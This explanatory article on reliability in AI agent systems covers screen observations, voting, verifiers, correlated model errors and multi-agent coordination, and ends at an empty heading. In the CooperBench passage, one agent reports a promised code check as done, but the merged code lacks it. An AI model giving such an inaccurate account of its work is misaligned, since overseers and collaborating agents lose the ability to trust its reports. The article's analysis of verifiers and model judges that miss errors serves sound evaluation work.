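A software agent that operates a web browser or desktop often has both a screenshot and a text description of the buttons, fields and labels on the same screen. The description may be a web page's internal structure or the accessibility tree that screen readers for blind users rely on.

Screenshots and text descriptions have different weaknesses. In an example from *A11y-Compressor* (2026), a privacy pop-up covered a flight-booking page. An agent with only the screenshot recognised the pop-up but clicked in the wrong place. An agent with only the text description didn't recognise that the pop-up was blocking the page and tried to use the buttons behind it.

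Giving an agent both screenshots and the accessibility tree often helps, but not always. In *ProjGuard* (2026), adding the tree to screenshots raised Claude Opus 4.5's task completion from 61.5% to 68.0% but left GPT-5.2's at 59.0%. The combination also did best on the business software in *EntWorld* (2026). The tree alone was a poor substitute in older programs, where its descriptions are often incomplete.

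An agent can also read files and databases directly instead of relying on the screen. A screenshot of a spreadsheet cell displaying 1,240 doesn't show whether the cell contains that number or a formula, but a short program can check. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works mainly through code and hands work to a screen-operating assistant only when code can't do it. On 108 long desktop tasks, with partial credit, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 45.9% with a command shell alone, 54.8% with screenshots and 61.6% with the full system.

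Those scores don't isolate the value of a second channel, because the full system also had fresh assistants for subtasks and a final check, which the shell-only version lacked. But the shell-only version's low score does suggest that direct access to files isn't enough. The full system used its screen-operating assistant on only 28 of the 108 tasks, yet replacing that assistant with a weaker model reduced the overall score to 43.2%.

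### When the two views disagree

The text description can be out of date. If a price changes after the harness captures the page's structure but before it takes the screenshot, the agent gets two different prices. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle such conflicts by asking multiple-choice questions about what a screen displayed, first with the screenshot alone and then with a text description that contradicted it.

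Seven models answered 85 to 93% of the questions about web text correctly from the screenshot alone. When the researchers also gave them a description with the relevant words changed, the models gave the false answer 41 to 79% of the time. They switched to the false answer on 30 to 75% of the questions they had answered correctly from the screenshot. Two people given the same conflicting screenshots and descriptions followed the false description only 3% of the time.

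The test also includes real, unedited disagreements from live websites. When the description gave an outdated value for a clock, counter or price, four models followed it in 38 to 88% of cases. This part of the test is small, with 42 cases from 11 sites. When the description differed from the visible text only in wording, the models followed it in at most 8% of cases.

The description works well as a backup when the screenshot is unreadable. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the relevant part of the screenshot and left the description correct, accuracy rose from 54–59% without the description to 95–100% with it. But when both are readable and one is out of date, the models don't reliably give more weight to the better source. A larger model isn't necessarily better at this. Qwen3-VL, with 30 billion parameters, followed false descriptions more often than Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion.

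One such mistake can ruin a task. In short web tasks of up to six clicks, three open models normally succeeded 77 to 86% of the time. The researchers then falsified the description at the first step only. When a model followed the false description on a task that needed at least two clicks, it failed 97 to 100% of the time, even though every later observation was correct. The wrong click had already changed the page, and the models rarely recovered. The models had 7 to 30 billion parameters, so more capable agents may recover more often.

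Zhang and colleagues compared three remedies on single clicks, using four open models. Given a false description and no remedy, the models clicked the wrong thing 96 to 100% of the time.

- An instruction to trust the screenshot hardly changed the clicks. These agents had to choose an element from the text list, so the false description still determined where they clicked.
- A check that compared the chosen element with its image, and refused to click if they didn't match, prevented many wrong clicks. It also blocked 59 to 77% of the actions in which the views conflicted, so the agents completed no more tasks than before.
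- A third method made the same comparison, but after a mismatch it searched the screen for an element whose image did match. Errors fell to 56–75%.

The refusing check is like the two-sensor case because it detects a disagreement and stops. The third method does better because it collects more evidence before acting. When a stale description is the likely cause, capturing both views again at nearly the same moment is even simpler. If they still disagree, the agent can query the database or file behind the page.

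### Two channels with the same mistake

Agreement between a screenshot and a page's structure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same program produces both. If a shop's page displays yesterday's stock level, the screenshot and the structure both contain the old number. In the averaging formula, their errors about the actual stock then have a correlation close to one, even though their errors about what is on the screen may be nearly independent. Only a source independent of the page, such as the stock database, can reveal that the number is out of date.

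The same model also usually interprets both channels, so a misunderstanding of the task affects how it reads both. The final check in Yang and colleagues' system is meant to avoid this. It starts with only the user's instructions and inspects the saved files and databases without access to the agent's plan or explanations. In one case, it found that only 8 of 14 events had reached the calendar, although a copy in the downloads folder was complete.

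The check helped overall, since removing it lowered the average score from 61.6% to 57.5%. But it approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. Yang and colleagues counted only 14 of those approvals as misses that a check for missing files, wrong locations and similar defects could have caught. Most of the others involved wrong values or faulty reasoning. The check had read the right files, but it interpreted the source material the same way the agent had and reached the same wrong answer.

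## Repeated runs, voting and verifiers

A language model's output is partly random, so a harness can ask it the same question several times and take the most common answer. This kind of voting is an easy way to remove occasional mistakes. It doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake nearly every time, or when every run starts from the same wrong information. A verifier is a program, model or person that judges whether a step or result is correct. It can catch some of those errors if it has information the agent lacked.

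### One move per call

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that votes on every step of a very long task. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

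MAKER handles each move as follows:

1. A new call to the model receives only the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the position that results.
2. The harness rejects the reply if it runs past 750 tokens or has the wrong format, for example if the new position doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.
3. The harness keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. It passes the winning position to the next call.

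No call sees the earlier replies, so old mistakes can't prompt new ones as they did in the running-sum experiment.

### The chance that the right answer wins

Suppose each call independently gives the right answer with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same. Identical wrong answers are the worst case for voting, because different wrong answers would split their votes.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains r wrong votes, it contains r + k right ones, so its probability is p^(r+k) × (1 − p)^r. Now swap every vote. The wrong answer wins this mirrored sequence, which has probability p^r × (1 − p)^(r+k). The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio doesn't depend on r, so it is also the ratio between the total chances of a right and a wrong outcome. Those two chances add up to one, which gives

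P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table applies this to a million-step task with p = 0.99.

| Required lead k | Wrong answer wins | Chance of a perfect run | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 step in 100 | Practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead, k, from 3 votes to 4 adds a third to the cost and nearly triples the chance of success. Each extra vote makes errors about 99 times rarer, so k only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

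The number of model calls needed depends heavily on p, the probability that a single call gets a step right. For a 90% chance of completing a million steps, a model with p = 0.9 needs a winning margin of k = 8 votes, which takes about 10 calls per step. A model with p = 0.6 needs k = 40 and about 200 calls per step. If p is below 0.5 and the wrong answers agree, voting makes the result worse.

### Voting on steps or on whole runs

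A developer could instead repeat the whole task and vote on the final results. Suppose a task has 100 steps and p is 0.99. A single run succeeds 37% of the time. A majority vote among three complete runs succeeds only 30% of the time if the failed runs all give the same wrong answer. Voting on each step with k = 3 takes about as many calls as three complete runs and succeeds 99.99% of the time.

Failed runs often end in different wrong answers, so voting on whole runs is less bad than this. But even correct long runs rarely agree on every step. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, at 99% accuracy per move, a million-step solution would cost over 11,000 times as much with 1,000 moves per call as with one.

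### A million moves without an error

To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on a random sample of moves. Small models without extended reasoning made about as few errors as more advanced ones. They estimated that gpt-oss-20B would be cheapest, but used gpt-4.1-mini because its provider's service was more reliable. They estimate that this saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered.

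With k = 3, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. That took at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total, and nearly all the cost came from the first three rounds of voting. Roughly 1 in 1,000 replies of normal length was wrong. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run for k = 3 and 35% for k = 2.

The error rate rose to about 10% in replies longer than about 700 tokens. In one, the model tried to move disk 2 out from under disk 1, then repeated the same arguments until it ran out of space. Since about nine in ten of these long replies were right, the length limit mostly discards correct answers. This is worthwhile when another call is cheap, especially because long and malformed replies tended to cluster on the same moves. When the researchers accepted long replies and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on many more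 moves than independent errors would explain. Rejecting such replies removed some of this excess.

Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. The right move was disk 2 onto disk 13. The third peg's list ran from disk 14 at the bottom to disk 2 at the top, but two competing wrong answers both moved disk 13 onto disk 14, as if disk 14 were the top disk. They differed only in where disk 13 appeared in the new list, so the harness counted one misreading as two separate answers, which helped the right one win.

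### What the method requires

The prompt contained a strategy that determines every move, so the model never had to plan. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by the company behind MAKER, describes this as executing a known plan and leaves planning and verification for later work. In a preliminary test on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues let agents divide the problem themselves and also vote on the divisions. The system solved every five-digit problem and reached 95% on six-digit ones.

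The puzzle also has no hidden state. If the old position and the move are correct, the rules determine the new position, so MAKER never has to check a real set of disks. A coding agent can't tell from its last command alone whether a folder now exists, so the harness has to pass along an observation instead of a prediction.

Finally, the harness must recognize when two answers are equivalent. That is easy for a disk move but hard for an email or a program, since two good versions rarely match word for word. Even numerical answers can be hard to compare. In an early experiment with redundant programs at the Research Triangle Institute, small rounding differences made correct programs look as if they had failed.

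### When a step misleads every voter

The formula assumes that calls err independently. Suppose instead that one step in a million leads every call to the same wrong answer. The chance that a million-step task contains no such step is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

Increasing k cannot raise the chance of success above about 37%, because extra votes on a misleading step only make the wrong answer more likely to win. For a 99% chance of success, fewer than about one in 100 million steps can be misleading.

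Voting can fail at a step even if the step doesn't mislead every call. If 40% of calls give the right answer and 60% give the same wrong one, a vote with k = 3 picks the right answer 23% of the time, and a vote with k = 10 picks it less than 2% of the time.

Steps like this are hard to rule out by testing. Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and no move was wrong both times. At 95% confidence, the rate of double errors could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300 in the full puzzle. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when redundant software must fail extremely rarely, experiments can't justify the assumption that its separately written programs fail independently.

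### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers had hoped that separately written programs would contain different mistakes, so that a vote among them would almost always be right. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

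The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But on some inputs, as many as eight failed together.

Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares this experiment with a recent repeat. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, in a conclusion quoted on the blog of Ganssle, an editor who writes about embedded systems. They had suspected before the experiment that people working separately would make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, and the students gave very similar answers when a questionnaire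 asked what they had found hardest.

The result was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some supporters of the method of making inaccurate statements about their work. The two researchers had limited their conclusion to the particular problem they studied.

Voting could still be useful despite the shared failures in this experiment. Even on an input where eight of the 27 programs failed, three programs chosen at random would include two or more of the failing ones only 20% of the time. The chance was presumably lower on most inputs with shared failures. But the experiment does show that multiplying the programs' small failure rates together is not a valid way to estimate how often they fail together.

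In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents from five vendors. Shape of Code reports that the agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 in each of three languages, and that 21 of the programs failed the acceptance test.

| Programs | Shared failures expected if independent | Shared failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
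| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but in Pascal and Rust they failed together about 70 times as often as expected, an even higher ratio than the students'. The three observed counts are almost identical, which suggests that the same few hundred inputs caused failures in every language. Either a shared misreading of the specification or a mistake that the models had all learned from similar code would produce this pattern.

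### Language models that share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses published results from two leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
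| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they shared neither. Using models from several vendors therefore gives less protection than it seems to, and that protection may shrink as models improve. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

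The agreement rate doesn't measure how often two models are wrong together, which matters just as much for a vote. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. They then give the same wrong answer on 0.6% of all questions if their errors are independent, and on 6% if they fail on exactly the same questions.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures both effects at once. It takes the pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four example pairs of models. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Kim and colleagues, who counted only cases where both models were wrong. The wide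 range shows that a developer should measure the errors of the particular models that will vote together.

Voting cannot select the right answer if none of the voters give it. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. Some of these questions may have a faulty answer key. The models are also old, and today's would probably get some of the 160 right.

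### A vote on a false record

Voters can agree on a wrong answer even if none of them makes a mistake. Suppose a running total is 40 but is recorded as 41, and the next number is −15. Voters that add correctly will all answer 26 instead of 25. Voting can correct errors in reasoning, but not an error in the input that all the voters share.

In MAKER, each call's only information about the disks is the position that won the previous vote. If a wrong position won, every later vote would build on it.

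The new-folder example shows how much each remedy can help. Suppose the agent's record wrongly includes the folder 2% of the time, and the agent chooses the wrong next command 1% of the time even when its record is right. As before, when the folder is missing, a listing still shows it 1% of the time. Suppose also that the agent creates the folder whenever a listing doesn't show it.

| Before the next command | Extra calls | Chance of going wrong |
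|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3.0% |
| Vote with k = 3 | About 2 | 2.0% |
| List the parent folder | 1 | 1.0% |
| List the folder, then vote | About 3 | 0.02% |

The vote removes only the 1% that comes from bad choices. The listing takes half the resources and removes nearly all of the 2% that comes from a wrong record. The 0.02% in the last row is the chance that the record and the listing are both wrong (1% of 2%), which voting cannot fix.

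Repeating the whole run has an advantage over voting on single steps here, because each run makes its own observations and keeps its own record. If one run misreads a web page, the others may read it correctly. But if the page itself is out of date, all the runs will copy the same wrong value.

### Tests, environment checks and model judges

A verifier with a simple rule can succeed where a vote fails. On move 10,241, a program that checked whether the disks on each peg got smaller from bottom to top would have rejected both wrong answers. MAKER's format check only made sure that all 20 disks were present.

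A verifier can accept a wrong result, called a miss, or reject a correct one, called a false rejection. How often each occurs depends largely on what the verifier observes.

| Method | What it observes | Evidence on misses | What it may share with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Other answers to the same question | Passes any error that most voters make | Model, instructions and record |
| Executable test | A program's behaviour on chosen inputs | 21 of Knight and Leveson's 27 accepted programs later failed at least once | A misreading of the specification |
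| Environment check | Files, databases and other results | Yang and colleagues' final check approved 68 of 76 imperfect results | Instructions and source material |
| Model judge | The answer, and often the agent's explanation | Passes wrong answers that the judge would give too | Training data, instructions and often the record |

These figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For example, the 21 programs failed very rarely, while the imperfect results in Yang and colleagues' study had errors that mattered for the task.

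Executable tests miss rare faults because they cover only some inputs. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 has an 82% chance of passing 200 random tests. Apart from problems such as rounding, a test with the right expected output doesn't reject a correct program. But if an agent writes both the program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, and the tests will then pass the wrong program and reject a correct one.

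Of these methods, only a check against the environment can reveal a false record. A coded check is nearly exact for a narrow question, such as whether a file exists. The check in the table was broader and relied on a model, which often misread the source material in the same way as the agent.

Model judges are the most flexible verifiers and the most likely to share the agent's mistakes. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as a judge and marked another model's answer correct when it matched the judge's. In an invented example, an agent is right on 80 of 100 questions and a judge on 90. Both are wrong on 8 questions, and on 5 of those they choose the same wrong answer. The judge then passes 5 of the agent's 20 wrong answers, a miss rate of 25%. It rejects the 2 right answers on which only the judge was wrong, a false-rejection rate of 2.5%. The agent's measured score is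 83, which is 3 points too high.

A judge weaker than the agent errs the other way and underrates it. If the agent is right on 95 questions, its 5 errors are all among the judge's 10, and the two give the same wrong answer on 3 of them, the agent scores only 93. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A judge that runs code or looks up sources would avoid some of these errors, because it would no longer depend only on its own answers.

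### When a verifier beats another vote

The two methods are easy to compare in terms of odds. Let m be a verifier's miss rate and f its false-rejection rate. If the harness requests new answers until the verifier accepts one, the odds that the accepted answer is right are

p/(1 − p) × (1 − f)/m

A verifier with m = 5% and f = 10% therefore multiplies the odds by 18. Increasing the lead by one vote multiplies them by p/(1 − p), which is 99 for p = 0.99 but only 9 for p = 0.9. So the verifier helps more than an extra vote of lead when p is below about 0.95, and less when p is above it.

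Voting and verifiers differ most on hard steps. If p is 0.3 and the wrong answers agree, voting lowers the chance of success below 30%. The same verifier raises that chance from 30% to 89%, with about three attempts on average. Generating many attempts at a difficult program can therefore be worthwhile if good tests exist.

This formula also assumes independence. If a verifier always accepts one popular wrong answer, more attempts only give the model more chances to produce it. Before relying on a verifier, a developer should therefore measure how often it misses mistakes the agent actually makes.

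### Votes compared with larger models

Sinha and colleagues tested whether voting could replace reasoning or a larger model in the running-sum task. They had the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answer without reasoning and took a majority vote at each turn. They sampled enough answers to use as many tokens as the model uses when it writes out its reasoning. Voting improved performance only slightly. It didn't match a larger model that also answered without reasoning, and it fell far short of written reasoning.

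The voting formula suggests why. In one version of the test, the model had to add two numbers per turn. Models of this kind can rarely do that without reasoning, so p was low and voting could do little to improve accuracy. With one number per turn, p was higher, but every voter saw the same history of earlier mistakes, so their errors were probably not independent.

MAKER's success is consistent with this, because each of its calls could reason in writing, had a fresh context, and was already right about 99.9% of the time. Sinha and colleagues also note that repeated sampling has worked well on mathematics and common-sense questions. A developer should first make each call accurate, by using smaller steps, allowing room to reason or choosing a better model, and then use voting to correct the remaining errors.

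### Which steps deserve the cost

Votes on one step can run at the same time, so they add cost but little delay. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be. For p = 0.99 and independent errors, raising the required lead by one vote adds about one call per step, but each increase prevents far fewer errors than the previous one.

| Change in lead | Errors prevented | Worthwhile if a mistake costs more than |
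|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 1 in about 100 steps | About 100 calls |
| From 2 to 3 | 1 in about 9,900 | About 10,000 calls |
| From 3 to 4 | 1 in about 980,000 | About 1 million calls |

In the Towers of Hanoi, one wrong move can waste a million-step run, so it makes sense to require a lead of three or four votes. In ordinary work, most mistakes take fewer than 100 calls to repair, and requiring even a two-vote lead is wasteful. The exceptions are steps that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and steps whose results are reused many times later, such as building the table behind every figure in a report.

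By the same reasoning, listing the parent folder, which takes one call, is justified if building on a folder that doesn't exist would waste more than about 50 calls. Every vote in the table has a higher threshold, so the harness should usually check the record first and vote only if the choice is still difficult.

For actions with outside effects, the harness should hold a vote on the proposed actions and carry out only the winner. For example, three agents can each safely propose a payment, but the harness should send only one.

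## Coordination among agents with different estimates

Unlike agents that vote on the same question, agents that divide up a job answer different questions, each from its own estimate of the environment. Their results have to fit together, but they may not fit even if every agent does its part correctly.

### Two sound plans with a wrong result

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records an example on a live computer cluster. A faulty update had left three services running a bad version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of these services, called a canary, which would later receive a small share of live traffic.

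Agent A listed the services and found three to repair. At 4.5 seconds, agent B looked up which version its service was running, and at 6.1 seconds it created a canary with the same bad version. At 8.2 seconds, A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad version. A's final check listed the canary, but A judged that it wasn't part of the incident.

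If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up with the good version. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired version, and if B had gone first, A's list would have included the canary. Every observation was accurate when the agent made it, but A's list went out of date at 6.1 seconds and B's reading at 8.2 seconds, and neither agent noticed.

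The canary run fails serializability, the standard database engineers use for such cases. Serializability requires the outcome to match what the agents would have produced by working one at a time in some order.

Overwriting is a simpler conflict. Two agents read the same file, each adds a line to its own copy, and the second one to save removes the first one's line. In a test that *S-Bus* (2026) describes, four agents wrote to the same entry in a store that kept only the latest write. Changes disappeared without warning in all 20 trials.

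Agents can also duplicate work, for example when two of them notice a missing function and both write it. One agent may also wait for a message that a database is ready, while another assumes that creating the database was a sufficient signal. The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" waited 81 turns for a reply from someone it had never contacted.

### Agents that can message each other

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well two agents cooperate on 652 programming tasks. Each agent has to add a different feature to the same open-source library. The features are compatible, but their reference solutions have conflicting code in 77% of the tasks. The agents work on separate copies of the library and can message each other at any time. Afterwards, the researchers merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features.

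Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent adding both features. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly improve success.

Messages helped most when they were early and specific. Merge conflicts occurred in 29% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 52% of other runs. But agents that edit different lines can still write incompatible code. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines to edit but never discussed the values their code should use.

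Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly announced its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, and in 26%, communication broke down, for example because a direct question got no answer. Broken promises are hard to notice because neither agent can see the other's copy of the code. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it was done, but the merged code didn't contain it. If the agent had pasted the new lines into its message, its partner could have checked them.

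On 46 of the tasks, success fell as agents were added, from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some decline is expected if each added agent brings another feature that has to work. If the features succeeded or failed independently, a 69% success rate with two agents would imply about 57% with three and 47% with four. The actual rates were well below that, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

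### The coordinated-attack problem

In CooperBench, all the messages arrived, but the agents often failed to use them. When messages can also get lost, no exchange of confirmations can make two agents certain that they will act together.

The standard example has two generals camped on opposite sides of a city. They win if they attack together, but an army that attacks alone is destroyed. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn" but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. General B sends a confirmation but doesn't know whether it arrived, and so doesn't know whether A will attack. If A acknowledges the confirmation, A doesn't know whether the acknowledgment arrived, and so doesn't know whether B will attack.

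Sending more messages doesn't help. If some exchange guaranteed that the generals attack together, there would be one that did so with the fewest messages. The sender of its last message couldn't tell whether it arrived, so he would have to attack either way. The receiver would then also have to attack either way, or the guarantee would fail. The last message would therefore be unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that no exchange with fewer messages works. Only a plan that needs no messages, such as a date fixed before the generals parted, can guarantee that they attack together.

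The generals lack common knowledge of the plan. They would need to know the plan, know that they both know it, know that they both know that, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds only one level, so no finite number of messages is enough. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, credits Halpern and Moses with proving that agents can't attain common knowledge in asynchronous systems, where there is no limit on how long a message may take.

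In practice, agents can settle for a high probability that a message arrived. If the network loses 10% of messages independently and agent A sends its plan five times before going ahead, agent B misses all five only once in 100,000 cases. The risk is higher if the network sometimes fails for a minute at a time, because all five messages may then be lost together.

Agents often do better to avoid actions that have to happen together. Suppose agent B adds a column to a database and agent A has to start using it. If A checks for the column and starts using it only after finding it, a lost message causes a delay but no damage.

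### Counting the same evidence twice

A message that arrives can also mislead an agent if its content isn't new. Suppose robot A estimates that a parcel is 25 m down the corridor, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, or a variance of 0.04 m². It tells robot B, which has made no measurement and simply stores A's estimate. Later, B reports the same estimate back to A. If A treats this as independent evidence, its new variance is

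1 / (1/0.04 + 1/0.04) = 0.02 m²

A's variance has halved, although no robot has measured anything. If the robots repeat the exchange ten times, A's variance falls by a factor of 1,024 and its standard deviation to about 6 mm, but the estimate may still be wrong by 20 cm. When A then gets a measurement with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, its Kalman gain is only about 0.001, so the measurement barely changes the estimate.

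The best remedy is to give each measurement an identifier and send it with every estimate that uses the measurement. A can then see that B's report depends only on A's own measurement. Tracking the identifiers becomes difficult in large teams, where an estimate may combine hundreds of measurements that reached the agent by different routes.

Covariance intersection is a cautious way to combine two estimates when nobody knows how much evidence they share. For estimates x_A and x_B with variances V_A and V_B, it calculates

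1/V = ω/V_A + (1 − ω)/V_B

x = V × [ω·x_A/V_A + (1 − ω)·x_B/V_B]

The software chooses the weight ω, between 0 and 1, that makes V smallest. The weights of the two terms add to 1, whereas ordinary fusion of independent estimates gives each term a weight of 1. If B returns A's own estimate, V is 0.04 for any ω, so A gains no false confidence.

For a single quantity, covariance intersection keeps the more precise of the two estimates. It is more useful when agents know different things. Suppose robot A's estimate of a parcel's position has a standard deviation of 0.1 m along the corridor and 1 m across it, and robot B's has the reverse. With ω = 0.5, the combined standard deviation is about 0.14 m in both directions. It would be 0.10 m if the robots' errors were known to be independent, so allowing for possible correlation adds about 4 cm.

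If each agent's variance was right, the calculated variance is never too small, however strongly the two errors are correlated. The method can't correct an agent that was already biased or overconfident.

Language-model agents can count the same evidence twice even when they aren't combining numerical estimates. For example, one agent might guess that a date field uses London time, another might copy the guess into a shared summary, and the first might then read the summary as confirmation. Recording the original source of each claim would show that both statements come from one guess. Even conclusions that similar models reach separately are not fully independent.

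### Catching up after someone else's change

In *SyncMind*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well coding agents recover when their picture of a repository is out of date because a colleague has changed the code. They built the test cases from the history of 21 GitHub repositories. For each case, they took the current version of a repository and rolled back one function until the tests failed, so the agent starts with one old function in an otherwise up-to-date repository. The old function is the test itself in half of the evaluation cases and code that the test depends on in the other half.

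This produced 24,332 cases, and the researchers evaluated seven models on about 300 of them. An agent had 30 turns to make the tests give the same results as in the current version. It could explore the repository, propose a solution, or ask a simulated colleague who knew about the change and the right solution.

| Agent | Recovered alone | Recovered when it could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.2% | 33.7% |
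| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 8.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working alone, identified the right function in 56% of cases but recovered in only half as many cases. No agent asked for help in more than 4.9% of its turns. Successful agents tended to ask early, but asking early may not have caused their success.

In a separate test, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini full instructions for the repair, and it succeeded in 86% of cases, compared with about 4% on its own. The instructions contained the solution, so an ordinary answer from a colleague would help less. But the result shows that the model could carry out most of the repairs when given the solution.

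The models date from 2024, so current ones would probably recover much more often. The benchmark also stores the outdated picture as old code in the repository, where any agent can read it, and a failing test points to it. The canary case is harder in this respect, because no test failed and both agents believed they were finished.

### How often coordination is to blame

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), by Cemri and colleagues, sorts failures into 14 types in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares found in more than 200 runs of seven systems:

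- 42% were problems of specification, such as unclear tasks or roles.
- 37% were misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input.
- 21% were problems in verifying the result.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a language model labelled the 1,642 runs in MAST's larger collection. The percentages above come from the smaller set.

Coordination accounts for a smaller share of failures when each failure is traced to its origin. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, only 11 began with an error in messages, delegation or other coordination records. This is consistent with MAST, which labels the kinds of failure that appear in a run, wherever they began, because a single agent's mistake can lead to a coordination failure several messages later.

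The agents in MAST's systems also shared an orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that act for different people or organisations and keep some information private. Some of its failure types have no counterpart in MAST, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a capability it needs.

### When a team beats a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that checked and combined the work. In decentralised teams the agents debated, and hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and direct messages between agents. The study tested 260 configurations across nine models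 and six benchmarks, as one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. Teams and single agents had the same overall token budget.

The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
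| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Sequential planning | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can study company filings while another reads the news. The planning tasks, which involve making objects in a version of Minecraft, are harder to divide. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting was needed. The token budget was fixed, so every message also left fewer tokens for reasoning.

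Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The results in the table roughly fit this rule, although the best team on office tasks improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. With only six benchmarks, it is hard to separate the effect of single-agent success from the effect of how easily each task divides. The interaction behind the rule in the statistical model is also only a tendency once the analysis accounts for similarities between configurations on the same benchmark.

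The study is often quoted for its finding that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. No team could have failed 17 times as often as the single agents, or even twice as often, because the single agents failed on 53% of tasks on average.

Kim and colleagues put task-level amplification, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, at about 1.1 to 1.3. The ratios calculated from their average success rates are slightly lower, about 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones. The trace-level factor was not a significant predictor of success on its own. The independent teams' outputs were only joined together, so their poor results are not evidence against voting.

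### A hub that checks the work

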